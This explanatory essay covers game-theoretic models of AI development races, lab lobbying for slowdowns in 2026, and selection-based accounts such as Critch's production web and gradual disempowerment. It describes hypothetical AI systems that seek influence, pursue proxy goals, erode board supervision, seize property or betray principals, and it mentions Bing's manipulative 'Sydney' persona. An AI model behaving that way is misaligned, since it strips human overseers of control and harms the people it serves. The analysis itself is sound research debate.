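With r at 0.25 percent a month, κ at 7.5 percent and π at one half, three racing labs delay only if V is at least 8.25 percent. Under a common rule, the labs arrive together and no lab's chance of winning changes, so a V of 0.25 percent is enough for them to delay.

If one lab adopts the slow pace alone, its rivals reduce the share of their computing power that they use for research from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That drop in risk is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. As in the older model, the chance of catastrophe rises with the number of competitors, from 53 percent with two labs to 81 percent with four.

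Openness can help, though, because if every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, labs would publish late or withhold some findings, and foreign rivals could also use the findings.

These numbers illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule reduces it to about 4 percent, a much smaller gain than in the 75 percent scenario. When that chance is below about 12 percent, no value of κ makes the labs race at the assumed speed. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the danger at 5 to 10 percent, although those surveys did not ask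 about a full-speed race. The model leaves out what labs earn from customers during the race and what the public gains from better AI, so 69 months is not an estimate of the best pace for society.

### Which game developers are in

Researchers disagree about which of the basic games best describes the race. The teams in the 2013 model face something close to a prisoner's dilemma when enmity is high. Katzke and Futerman's 2024 "Manhattan Trap" treats the race as a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield asked in 2019 what would make cooperation between developers more likely, without building a formal model. In terms of the payoff tables at the start, cooperation gets easier when developers trust each other more, gain more from mutual restraint, lose less by being the only careful one, or get less from cheating or all-out racing.

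Much of the disagreement is about whether one side's restraint makes a disaster less likely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the bleaker view that it does not. If a disaster would also harm a developer equally whoever caused it, the expected harm is the same whether the developer races or holds back, so only the fear of coming second affects its choice.

That reasoning works if somebody is going to build the system anyway. If stopping makes a rival more likely to stop as well, the harm from a disaster no longer cancels out, because stopping then makes the disaster less likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes this case. It accepts that supporters of racing describe a prisoner's dilemma, but argues that they overestimate the prize and overlook how far their own racing provokes their opponents. I think whether a developer should race depends on how rivals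 would respond, which is an empirical question.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose to race toward superintelligence or to pause. The game they face, and so their choice, depends on how far apart they are, how much the winner gains, how much harm an uncontrolled system would do, and how uncertain the technology is. If that harm is great enough, a moratorium is in each state's own interest.

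Skeptics point out that the people who build AI bear much of the risk themselves, which already gives them a reason to be careful. Export controls, tariffs and regulation also slow progress, and politicians who impose them can take the credit while everyone shares the losses. If these restraints are strong enough, the current pace may be close to what developers would choose together, and there would be no coordination failure to fix.

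AI-risk researchers usually argue that a developer considers only the risk it adds to what its competitors would create anyway, while a small lead can make the difference between enormous profits and bankruptcy. Developers might therefore want an extra year or two for safety testing, even if hardly any want a permanent ban.

### The lobbying test

Skeptics have proposed a test of whether developers want a slower pace. Developers who want everyone to slow down, but can't risk doing so alone, should go as fast as they can while lobbying for rules that slow everyone. When skeptics first proposed the test, they saw no such lobbying and concluded that developers probably did not want a much slower pace.

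By the end of 2026 that argument was out of date. In January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every company and country joined, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also preferred a slower pace but doubted that anyone could enforce an agreement. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter followed in July. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that its signatories included senior executives. The signatories asked the US government to help develop tools for slowing down later, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

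On September 12, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, that Hassabis said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right".

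The proposals became more specific on November 30. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column, Amodei suggested a law that would let the government block training or releases and impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, under which labs would prove their safeguards before each new threshold. Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

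Developers who agree that the pace should be slower can still disagree about the terms. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* describes this problem for developers who want their AI systems to be compatible. Each would rather agree than not, but if they deal with each other repeatedly, each has a reason to hold out for the agreement it likes best. The same could happen in negotiations over a slowdown, because a waiting period and a capability limit would affect companies differently.

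In Congress, the clearest common ground was on disclosure and outside audits, milder measures that would not directly limit how fast anyone develops AI. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Representative Sam Liccardo said both large developers and safety advocates supported them.

### Why lobbying is weak evidence about payoffs

Developers with very different motives could support the same rule:

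| A developer that… | Would slow down if its rivals verifiably did | Would want a rule that slows everyone |
|---|---|---|
| is in a stag hunt | Yes | Yes |
| is in a prisoner's dilemma | No | Yes |
| prefers the race to a general slowdown | No | No |
| expects the rule to hurt its rivals more | Not necessarily | Yes |

Sincere lobbying is therefore evidence against a preference for racing, but it doesn't show whether the race is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. A company may also lobby simply to gain an advantage. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, made that charge when he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large labs can absorb the fixed cost of audits but the makers of small custom models cannot.

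The charge fits some proposals better than others. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, would place its main duties on companies that train the most capable models and its lightest on companies that only use other firms' tools. But the wider package would override some state AI laws, which gives large developers another reason to support it.

A rule that slows everyone equally preserves the leader's lead. Support from companies that are behind is therefore more informative than support from the leaders. Sacks himself described Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly at the frontier, so the endorsements from Hassabis and Musk, who run other companies, are some evidence against his reading. Musk's endorsement is weaker evidence because he added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO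 Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would widen the gap between what companies have built and what their rivals can see, which makes restraint harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

In a September post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), Sacks had made a different argument, that the leading labs should "go ahead" and slow down without asking anyone's permission if they thought their models were dangerous. But a developer that refuses to stop alone may sincerely believe its models are dangerous, since racing is the best reply to a racing rival in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Sacks's argument is stronger if two companies do control the frontier, because they would need only each other's agreement. Amodei answers that some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult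 and need government support.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on September 29, is even weaker evidence of what they want, because a company could sign it whether it wanted to slow down or intended to race. It commits them to internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. As Gan points out, it is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, racing carries a 54 percent chance of catastrophe even if audits lead every lab to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety. With the same safety effort under a common rule, the chance is 4 percent.

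Promises about the distant future have a similar weakness. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does. OpenAI doesn't have to do anything until such a project appears, and it can dispute whether a rival qualifies.

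Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence. In September, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that no company supporting Amodei had named a model it would delay. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reported that by November 30 Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. A company that cared only about winning would be unlikely to give up six weeks for show. But it might do so to avoid lawsuits over a dangerous product, an explanation Sacks had already offered for why labs would slow down.

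The most informative evidence would be what a developer does after a rival has verifiably slowed down, because it would slow down too in a stag hunt but keep racing in a prisoner's dilemma. Embedded evaluators could make this observable. The answer might still depend on the rival, since a developer can be in a stag hunt with a competitor it trusts and still prefer to race against a foreign government. Amodei, for example, wants American companies to slow down together but rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

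## How competition can push out human interests without anyone choosing it

In the race models, the outcome depends on what developers want and what they expect their rivals to do. Selection models leave preferences out. In these models, some firms, states or agents grow faster than others, and the faster-growing kind eventually makes up nearly the whole population, even if none of them wanted that.

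### Moloch

In *Meditations on Moloch*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) asked why societies keep arrangements that everyone in them dislikes. He took the title from an Allen Ginsberg poem in which the god Moloch stands for whatever turns civilization against its own people.

Suppose many parties compete for something, such as profit or territory, and one finds that it can get more by giving up something else it values. Parties that make this trade outgrow those that refuse, which shrink or disappear. Once all the survivors have made the trade, it no longer gives any of them an advantage, but they have still lost what they gave up. Alexander expects this to continue until the competitors have nothing left to trade away.

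His example is an island of rats that spend their spare time on art. When the island fills up, a sect that gives up art has more time to look for food, so more of its young survive. If the sect starts as 1 percent of the population and its members leave 5 percent more surviving young per generation than the other rats, it makes up 99 percent after about 190 generations. No rat has to dislike art or change its mind for this to happen.

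The essay mixes this process with coordination failures of the kinds described earlier. In one of its examples, the citizens of a country give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, because everyone must help kill anyone who stops or who fails to enforce the rule. That is a coordination failure in the strict sense, and the citizens could end it by all stopping at once. The rats' problem is harder because, even if every rat agreed to keep making art, any group that later broke the agreement would outgrow the rest. Somebody would have to enforce the agreement forever.

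Alexander names four things that have so far kept competition from destroying everything people value. Resources are sometimes so plentiful that even the wasteful survive. Bodies have limits, so a slave owner who starves his slaves gets less work out of them. Firms and politicians have to please customers, workers and voters. People also coordinate through governments, guilds, religions and social codes. He expects technology to weaken all four. For instance, a coffee plantation can't cut wages too far while it needs pickers, but it has no reason to employ them once a robot picks coffee more cheaply.

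The only lasting remedy he sees is a "Gardener", a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is strong enough to suppress all competition. He finds some merit in monarchy for the same reason, since a king has already won and no longer has to compete. Critics answered that kings do still compete, because they depend on generals and officials who might replace them.

The argument also depends on traits persisting from one generation to the next. Alexander discusses a Christian movement whose members try to have as many children as possible and expect to outnumber everyone else within a few generations. By the movement's own account, 80 percent of very religious children leave the church as adults, which ruins the plan. Software is copied far more faithfully than parents pass on beliefs. That would help a ruthless strategy spread, but it would also help preserve an AI system's instruction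 to look after people.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how selection among firms might lead to human extinction. His story begins with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. The software turns out to be capable of nearly all the managers' work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies make deals faster, so they increasingly trade with one another. Eventually companies in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing can supply everything the others need. Critch calls this network the production web. It can run without outside input, and software and robots replace nearly all its human workers, who leave with generous payoffs.

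For a while people do very well, because the web sells them goods at very low prices. The low prices also make the companies hard to challenge in court, since American antitrust law applies mainly to harm to consumers. The companies stop using banks run by humans, which are too slow for them, and regulators lose the records they would need to follow what the companies are doing. By the time people are sure that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, they depend on the web too much to shut it down. The companies then use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

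Boards of directors could in principle stop this, but Critch later explained why he expects them not to. In his scenario, each automated chief executive at first meets its board regularly to check that it is still doing what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without meeting first. The software may warn the directors that it will serve them less well as a result, but they tell it to go ahead anyway.

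Critch tells several versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, companies automate engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate too and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and the stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends toward the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one member wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Changing a single member's mind may be harder than persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere. Similarly, fixing or shutting down one AI company might achieve little if the pressure to produce stayed the same.

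### Where would the owners lose out?

Paul Christiano, who also works on AI safety, asked when in this story the owners lose control of their companies. Researchers call an AI system aligned with someone if it tries to do what that person wants. A company run by aligned software would automate fully, join the web and produce as efficiently as its rivals, but it would spend the proceeds on what its shareholders wanted. Christiano saw no reason for it to stop doing so. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as other companies worked to secure electricity.

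Christiano also didn't see why an aligned AI chief executive would keep quiet. It could tell the board where competition was leading and ask for help in avoiding it. He considers software plainly misaligned if it keeps its owners happy with each decision while drifting away from what they really want. On that reading, Critch's story is about badly built AI, and the best remedy is to build it better.

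Christiano's other objection was that investors who spend money on human welfare would lose ground only very slowly to investors who reinvest everything. He estimated that if people save 99 percent of their income on average and one investor saves only 95 percent, that investor's share of the world falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. Taxes typically move far more than that from heavy savers to light savers, and war transfers property even faster.

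He also did not accept that companies focused on production would cooperate with one another better than their home countries do. An American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese rivals would lose out to one that sold them. Competition would therefore select against the generosity that was supposed to hold the web together.

Critch agreed that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run. He thought the danger came earlier, from company boards failing to bargain with one another. In his account, each board wants the others to keep up their checks, but dropping its own makes its company more competitive. The boards never reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law. Each chief executive is following the board's instructions, which include moving quickly.

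Critch also treats alignment as a matter of degree. He points out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, so tiny departures from what people want could add up to a complete loss. This would happen only if the errors compounded and nobody corrected them.

If the software is so good at making deals, it could presumably also negotiate an agreement to slow down. Critch answered that companies will find it easier to bargain over simple goals, such as producing more, than over human values, which are hard to write into a contract. Another participant in the exchange argued that governments would step in, because a handful of powers control most of the world's economy and honest AI advisers would warn their leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else. Critch replied that the change might come in steps too small to prompt a summit. For example, one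 country might let a more ruthless business culture develop, its rival might copy it to keep up, and leaders might become alarmed only after they had lost the power to reverse it. He put the chance of such a race ending in human extinction this century at 10 percent or more.

### The price of keeping human values

How far this would go depends on how much growth a firm or country loses during the transition by continuing to serve human values. Suppose its rivals grow at a rate g for a time t, which makes them larger by a factor of G = e^(gt). If the careful firm gives up a fraction c of that growth rate, it becomes larger by a factor of only G^(1 − c). Its size relative to its rivals is therefore multiplied by

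**G^(1 − c)/G = G^(−c)**

The table gives the proportion of its original relative size that the careful firm keeps:

| Growth rate given up (c) | Rivals grow 100-fold | Rivals grow 10,000-fold | Rivals grow a million-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 87% |
| 10% | 63% | 40% | 25% |
| 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

How far selection goes depends only on the total amount of growth, not the number of years it takes. If AI compressed centuries of growth into a decade, it would compress centuries of selection too. Selection could then matter sooner than people who dismiss it as too slow expect.

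If wealth grows in proportion to saving, Christiano's investor gives up about 4 percent of the growth rate. The formula then gives a loss of 31 percent over a 10,000-fold expansion, which is less than his rough estimate of half.

The cost of supporting people could be even smaller, because it need not rise with the economy. Suppose a firm spends 20 percent of its initial income on human needs and never increases the amount. Once its income has grown tenfold, that spending is only 2 percent of its income. When its rivals have grown by a factor of G, the firm has grown by a factor of 0.2 + 0.8G, so its size relative to theirs never falls by more than a fifth.

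Supervision is different because it can reduce a company's growth by a larger share as machines get faster. If a company's software works for nine days and then waits one day for the board to review its decisions, the company loses about 10 percent of its growth. If the software becomes nine times faster and the review still takes a day, the software finishes the same work in one day and spends half its time waiting, which would put the company in the bottom row of the table.

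Christiano therefore has the stronger argument about the cost of keeping people alive and comfortable. Critch has a stronger case on supervision, though he didn't estimate its cost. When Christiano asked why the ruthless culture would get ahead initially, Critch mostly described how it would spread after it got ahead. Better alignment would also reduce c directly, since a board that can trust its software needs fewer reviews.

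Patience can further reduce the competitive disadvantage of caring about something besides expansion. According to an older argument about space colonization, a civilization that wants to fill the universe with happy lives can expand as fast as one that cares only about expanding, if it waits to create those lives until there is little left to claim. Its spacecraft would need to carry only a few extra instructions. But the civilization would have to defend what it had claimed and keep its original goal.

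A smaller share doesn't necessarily make anyone poorer. In the 50 percent row, the careful firm still grows 100-fold while its rivals grow 10,000-fold. But a smaller share can leave the firm's owners with less of the things nobody can produce more of, such as land. If buyers divide up land in proportion to their wealth, the ratio of the owners' land to their rivals' falls to about a hundredth of what it was at the start.

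### Governments and firms that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument beyond firms. They argue that people influence the economy, the state and culture deliberately, through voting, strikes, boycotts and choosing what to buy, but also because these systems need human work and thought to run, and so have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. They think this second kind of influence matters more, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

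If AI replaces people at work, they lose the influence their work gave them, and their votes and purchases count for less. Problems in one system then spread to others, as when companies use their profits to lobby for weaker regulation. Eventually, people can no longer command resources or affect their own futures. This can happen without any AI system seeking power or disobeying anyone.

About 60 percent of US output goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. Most people can buy things because somebody pays them to work. If AI does the work more cheaply, they lose that income, and producers have less reason to make what people want. The process could reinforce itself, because young people won't train for jobs they expect to disappear, which gives employers more reason to automate.

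Good wages in the meantime would be weak evidence against this. In an illustrative model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while some tasks still need people, then collapse shortly before automation is complete. But people who lose their wages wouldn't necessarily lose their purchasing power, since they could live off capital or government payments. Kulveit and colleagues accept this, and distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but decide less and less, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford land, energy and food.

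Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rulers who wanted productive workers and motivated armies had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs human police, who may refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Critics of Alexander's monarch pointed to this same dependence, which automated security forces could remove.

The best evidence for this step comes from rentier states, which get their income mainly from sources such as oil and so depend less on taxing their citizens. Their governments tend to be less responsive to the public and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. *Position* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should tax AI now, while they still have a reason to look after their citizens. It also says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for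 Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two countries better illustrate relative disempowerment, because their citizens have little say in government but many live comfortably.

Institutions that exist before the money arrives may also survive it. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. Retired people are another partial counterexample, since they do little paid work and politicians still court their votes. But Norway still needs its citizens' labor, and retired people live among younger voters who expect to grow old themselves. Neither case shows what would happen if a government could do without nearly everyone at once, which no government has yet been able to do.

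The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that killed its followers would usually disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on ideas to one another could keep a harmful ideology going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues' early example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. News stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and users could then get unrelated models to imitate Sydney with a few lines of text. This did little harm, and AI companies now usually modify their models to prevent it. The episode is evidence that such patterns can spread, but also that companies can suppress them when they want to.

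A more recent study, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with language models. It counts users who defer to an AI system as disempowered only when deferring leaves them with, for example, a distorted picture of reality or value judgments that aren't really their own. This bears on selection because teams of people and AI might express values that people working alone would not, yet win business by being faster or more capable. Important work would then drift away from human values even with people still nominally doing it.

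### Would people notice and push back?

A healthy system might be able to correct an unhealthy one. For example, voters could make the government tax AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would move the problem from the economy to the state, because people would depend for their income on a state that no longer depended on their taxes. The warning is reasonable. It shows that people would need some hold over the government other than their taxes, but not that redistribution would fail.

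In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts of this kind include only the feedback that makes things worse. They depict a society sliding toward catastrophe without serious opposition, which he finds implausible given how often people have organized against new technologies or redirected them. He expects the prospect of advanced AI to provoke movements, countermovements and perhaps major conflict well before machines take over. Resistance would make a smooth decline less likely, though it wouldn't guarantee a good outcome.

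The 2026 campaign for an AI slowdown is some evidence for both sides. People at rival companies noticed the competitive pressure and asked for relief from it, but by the end of November they were no closer to a binding limit on speed than the boards in Critch's story.

Other critics think that good alignment would solve most of the problem. People could ask AI advisers where a policy or form of government was likely to lead, and avoid those that would leave them powerless. Defenders of the gradual account reply that companies and governments will own most of the AI systems and will align them with their own goals, which may differ from the public's. They also doubt that good advice is enough. If several states in an arms race each had a brilliant and loyal AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate peace, or they might find cleverer ways to threaten one another. Much of the dispute depends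 on the open question of whether collective-action problems get easier as everyone gets smarter.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* estimates that these scenarios are about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among a few people. It also argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, so handing decisions to aligned AI might give them more control over their circumstances, and refusing to do so could be a grave mistake. This is a fair criticism of treating every delegated decision as a loss, since a person who hires a good lawyer delegates a great deal but can still dismiss the lawyer.

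People can depend on AI without being permanently disempowered, as long as they can take decisions back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it. A company that automates its management but keeps people who could run it has not reached that point. If it lets those people go and its rivals do the same, the directors may still have the legal right to switch the software off, but they would have nobody to run the company in its place.

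## Where the economic and AI-risk models differ

A depositor who loses money in a bank run can open an account at another bank. A company that has let go of everyone who could run it without AI may never get a second chance. Economists and AI-risk researchers use much the same game theory, but they tend to make different assumptions about what can happen to the players:

| | Most economic models | Most accounts of AI risk |
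|---|---|---|
| **Players** | A fixed number of people, firms or states | AI agents may copy themselves or merge |
| **Preferences** | Stable | Training, persuasion or selection can change them |
| **Property** | Secure | Lasts only while nobody is able and willing to take it |
| **Rounds** | Many, or one that does little lasting harm | Possibly one decisive round |
| **Losses** | Recoverable | Possibly permanent |
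| **Outside enforcer** | A government or court | None strong enough |

Race models share features with both the economic and the AI-risk models. Their developers are fixed, like the firms in an economics textbook, but a disaster is irreversible and no court can prevent it.

### Who the players are and what they want

In February 2026 Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that most economic modeling of a world with human-level AI is irrelevant or misleading. He criticized work by the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, among others. Kulveit thinks economists usually get the mathematics right, so whether their conclusions hold depends on their assumptions, and the most doubtful assumptions are so common that economists leave them unstated.

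One such assumption is that the players are separate and countable. Economists often argue that people will keep their jobs because of comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still benefits from employing a secretary, since every hour she spends typing is an hour away from surgery. Kulveit replies that an AI system doesn't face this choice, because it can start another copy of itself to do the typing. The secretary's wage then can't exceed the cost of running the copy. If that cost were a ten-thousandth of the minimum wage, the theory of comparative advantage would still be true, but the secretary couldn't live on the pay.

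Copies of an AI system need chips and electricity. Thompson (2025) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that a superintelligence would leave simple work to people because its processing power has better uses. That makes sense while processing power is scarce, but nobody will pay a person more for an hour's work than it costs to rent chips that could do the same work. Wages therefore depend on whether scarcity raises the rent on each chip faster than better software reduces the number of chips the work requires.

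Economists usually take people's preferences as given. Kulveit compares people living alongside much more capable AI to a five-year-old, whose parents can often change what she wants just by pointing out the consequences. Influence like this would undermine the idea of coordination failure, because if AI systems could persuade everyone to like the worse outcome, it would by definition no longer be a failure. Kulveit suggests that the law might have to protect adults' minds from some kinds of influence, as it already protects children's.

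He also roughly calculates that if a conclusion depends on ten assumptions, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, all ten are right only 0.6 percent of the time. This figure probably exaggerates the problem. The assumptions are not independent, since a world with secure property probably has working courts too. A wrong assumption also doesn't always reverse the conclusion.

### Economics without secure property

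Kulveit's criticism is strongest on property. Ownership often consists of a database record that matters only while a state is able and willing to enforce it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) acknowledges that capable AI might ignore human property rights, seize all physical capital and leave people with no income. It then assumes that this won't happen and compares ways of sharing the gains from AI. Kulveit accepts such narrow models if they state their limits clearly, as this one does, but objects when people quote the conclusions without the limits.

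But some economists don't assume secure property. In 1954 Trygve Haavelmo modeled the choice between producing goods and taking them from others, and Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman later led a revival of the subject. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) surveys models in which the players have no authority above them, so a contract is binding only if the parties can enforce it themselves.

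In a standard version, two parties each divide their resources between "guns" and "butter". They then contest all the butter, and each party's chance of winning it equals its share of the guns:

**p₁ = G₁/(G₁ + G₂)**

If two sides each start with 100 units, each spends 50 on guns. With the rest, they make 100 units of butter in total, so each can expect 50. If both could reliably disarm, each would expect 100. So even if they never fight and divide the butter according to their strength, insecurity halves their output, which is a coordination failure in the broad sense.

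The weaker side can end up with as much as the stronger one. If one party starts with 120 units and the other with 80, each still spends 50 on guns and expects 50 units of butter. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. It arises because the poorer side has less to lose by producing little and more to gain by fighting over what the richer side makes.

That result assumes that both sides' guns are equally effective, so it may not be reassuring for people facing a richer AI system. If each side again has 100 units but one side's guns are a hundred times as effective, the model's equations imply that the stronger side spends 9 units on guns and expects 91 units of butter, while the weaker side spends 91 and expects 9.

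Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict And Power In The Absence Of Property Rights*, found that parties without property rights may cooperate even if they meet only once, although one may dominate the other. So economists have tools for the situation Kulveit describes. But Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, largely agree with his complaint about their profession. They write that economists rarely acknowledge their assumption of perfect and costless enforcement, and that research on conflict has had almost no influence on economic policy. The conflict models also keep the players and their preferences fixed, so they address only part of his criticism.

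### When the game can end for good

Much of the case for cooperation without an enforcer depends on repetition. With the payoffs in the first prisoner's dilemma table, the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation if the discount factor is at least 0.5. Suppose the players have a discount factor of 0.9, but each round also carries a chance q that the game ends for good and nobody receives anything afterward. The next round then has a weight of only

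**0.9 × (1 − q)**

| Chance that the game ends (q) | Weight of the next round | Can cooperation last? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | No |

Cooperation becomes impossible once q, the probability that the game ends, exceeds about 44 percent. Two researchers could therefore agree about the payoffs and the players' patience but make opposite predictions because they disagree about q.

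This calculation assumes that the players can't affect q. If only defection can end the game, the danger makes cooperation easier. For example, players with a discount factor of 0.45 are too impatient to cooperate in the ordinary game, because permanent cooperation is worth 5.45 to each of them and defecting is worth 5.82. If every round in which someone defects has a 50% chance of ending the game, defecting is worth only 5.29, and cooperation becomes the better choice. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model show restraint at high levels of risk for a similar reason.

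The danger is different again if the game ends only for the loser. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe two armed parties who contest a resource in each of two periods. A war in the first period eliminates the loser and destroys part of the resource in both periods. Suppose the resource is 200 units per period, the parties are equally armed, and a war would destroy 10 percent of the resource in each period.

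If only the first period mattered, the two sides would settle, because each would get 100 units by dividing the resource and an average of 90 by fighting. But in the second period, peace would require each side to spend another 45 units on arms, leaving it with 55. If they had fought in the first period, the winner would have 180 units in the second and no need to arm, an average of 90 for each side. With a discount factor of δ, war is worth 90 + 90δ and peace is worth 100 + 55δ, so war is the better choice when δ is above 0.29.

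Patience helps players cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but here it gives them a reason to fight. The example leaves out anything the loser would have produced, and including it would strengthen the case for peace.

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that a race to human-level AI lacks the features that make other collective-action problems easier to solve over time. Overfishing does visible damage, the same fleets deal with each other every season, and cheating gains them little once the fish are gone. In an AI race, developers can hide their progress, and the first to succeed might gain a permanent lead. The essay acknowledges that this lead is valuable only if the winner can control what it builds.

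The comparison fits the end of a race better than its beginning. AI companies release new models repeatedly and can learn from one another's early failures, so they have many chances to cooperate before any decisive round. However, a developer that sees the decisive round coming has a reason to defect just before it.

### Are smarter agents more dangerous to employ?

One complaint economists have about AI-risk research comes from the study of principals and agents. A principal, such as an investor, hires an agent, such as a fund manager, who knows things the principal doesn't. The agent may be able to use that advantage to earn more or work less, and economists call this gain an agency rent.

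The economist Robin Hanson applied this idea to a scenario by Paul Christiano, who criticized Critch's production web. In Christiano's scenario, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profits or few complaints to the police, until these measures no longer reflect what people want. Some systems also seek influence for themselves, and people eventually lose control.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson treated the AI-risk argument as a claim that agents become ruinous as they become more capable. He knew of no support for this claim in the research on agency. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and so as smart as possible, and still find only modest rents and losses. Hanson gave the example of a twelve-year-old monarch, who isn't obviously worse off with smarter advisers. He concluded that anyone who expects AI to be different has to explain why.

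In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2013 race model, replied with examples of real child monarchs. Richard III deposed the young Edward V of England, whom he was supposed to protect, and probably had him killed. In Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, the chief administrator deposed the ten-year-old king 36 days into his reign. Armstrong argued that economists find modest losses because they study places where institutions punish serious betrayal. One reader objected that a few examples prove little unless child rulers lost their thrones more often than adult rulers did. This objection weakens the examples but doesn't affect Armstrong's point about institutions.

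In *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed that literature and found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. They also found that small changes in a model's assumptions could change its results. Most models assumed that courts would enforce any contract, and nearly all assumed that the principal knew everything the agent could do. In many stories about AI accidents, people fail to forbid a catastrophic action because they never thought of it. Models that assume the principal knows every possible action exclude such accidents from the start, so they can't show that accidents are unlikely.

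Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario didn't require unusually large rents, because AI systems could collect ordinary ones for years and later use their wealth against people. Carlier and Davidson give the example of a worker who spends her wages on a gun and shoots her employer, which does terrible harm but isn't an agency rent.

Hanson replied that he was only claiming who has to provide the argument, and that people can dismiss any economic theory by saying its assumptions might be wrong. He thought that those who expect AI to surprise people in new ways should model this. That is a fair request, but research that assumes working courts can't show what agents would do without them.

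Carlier and Davidson think new models could help estimate how much wealth AI agents might collect. Complex tasks tend to increase rents, but AI systems that are easy to copy would compete with one another, which would reduce rents. They also expect people to stop using AI systems that they can't hold to a contract. This would protect people only if the systems broke small agreements before important ones.

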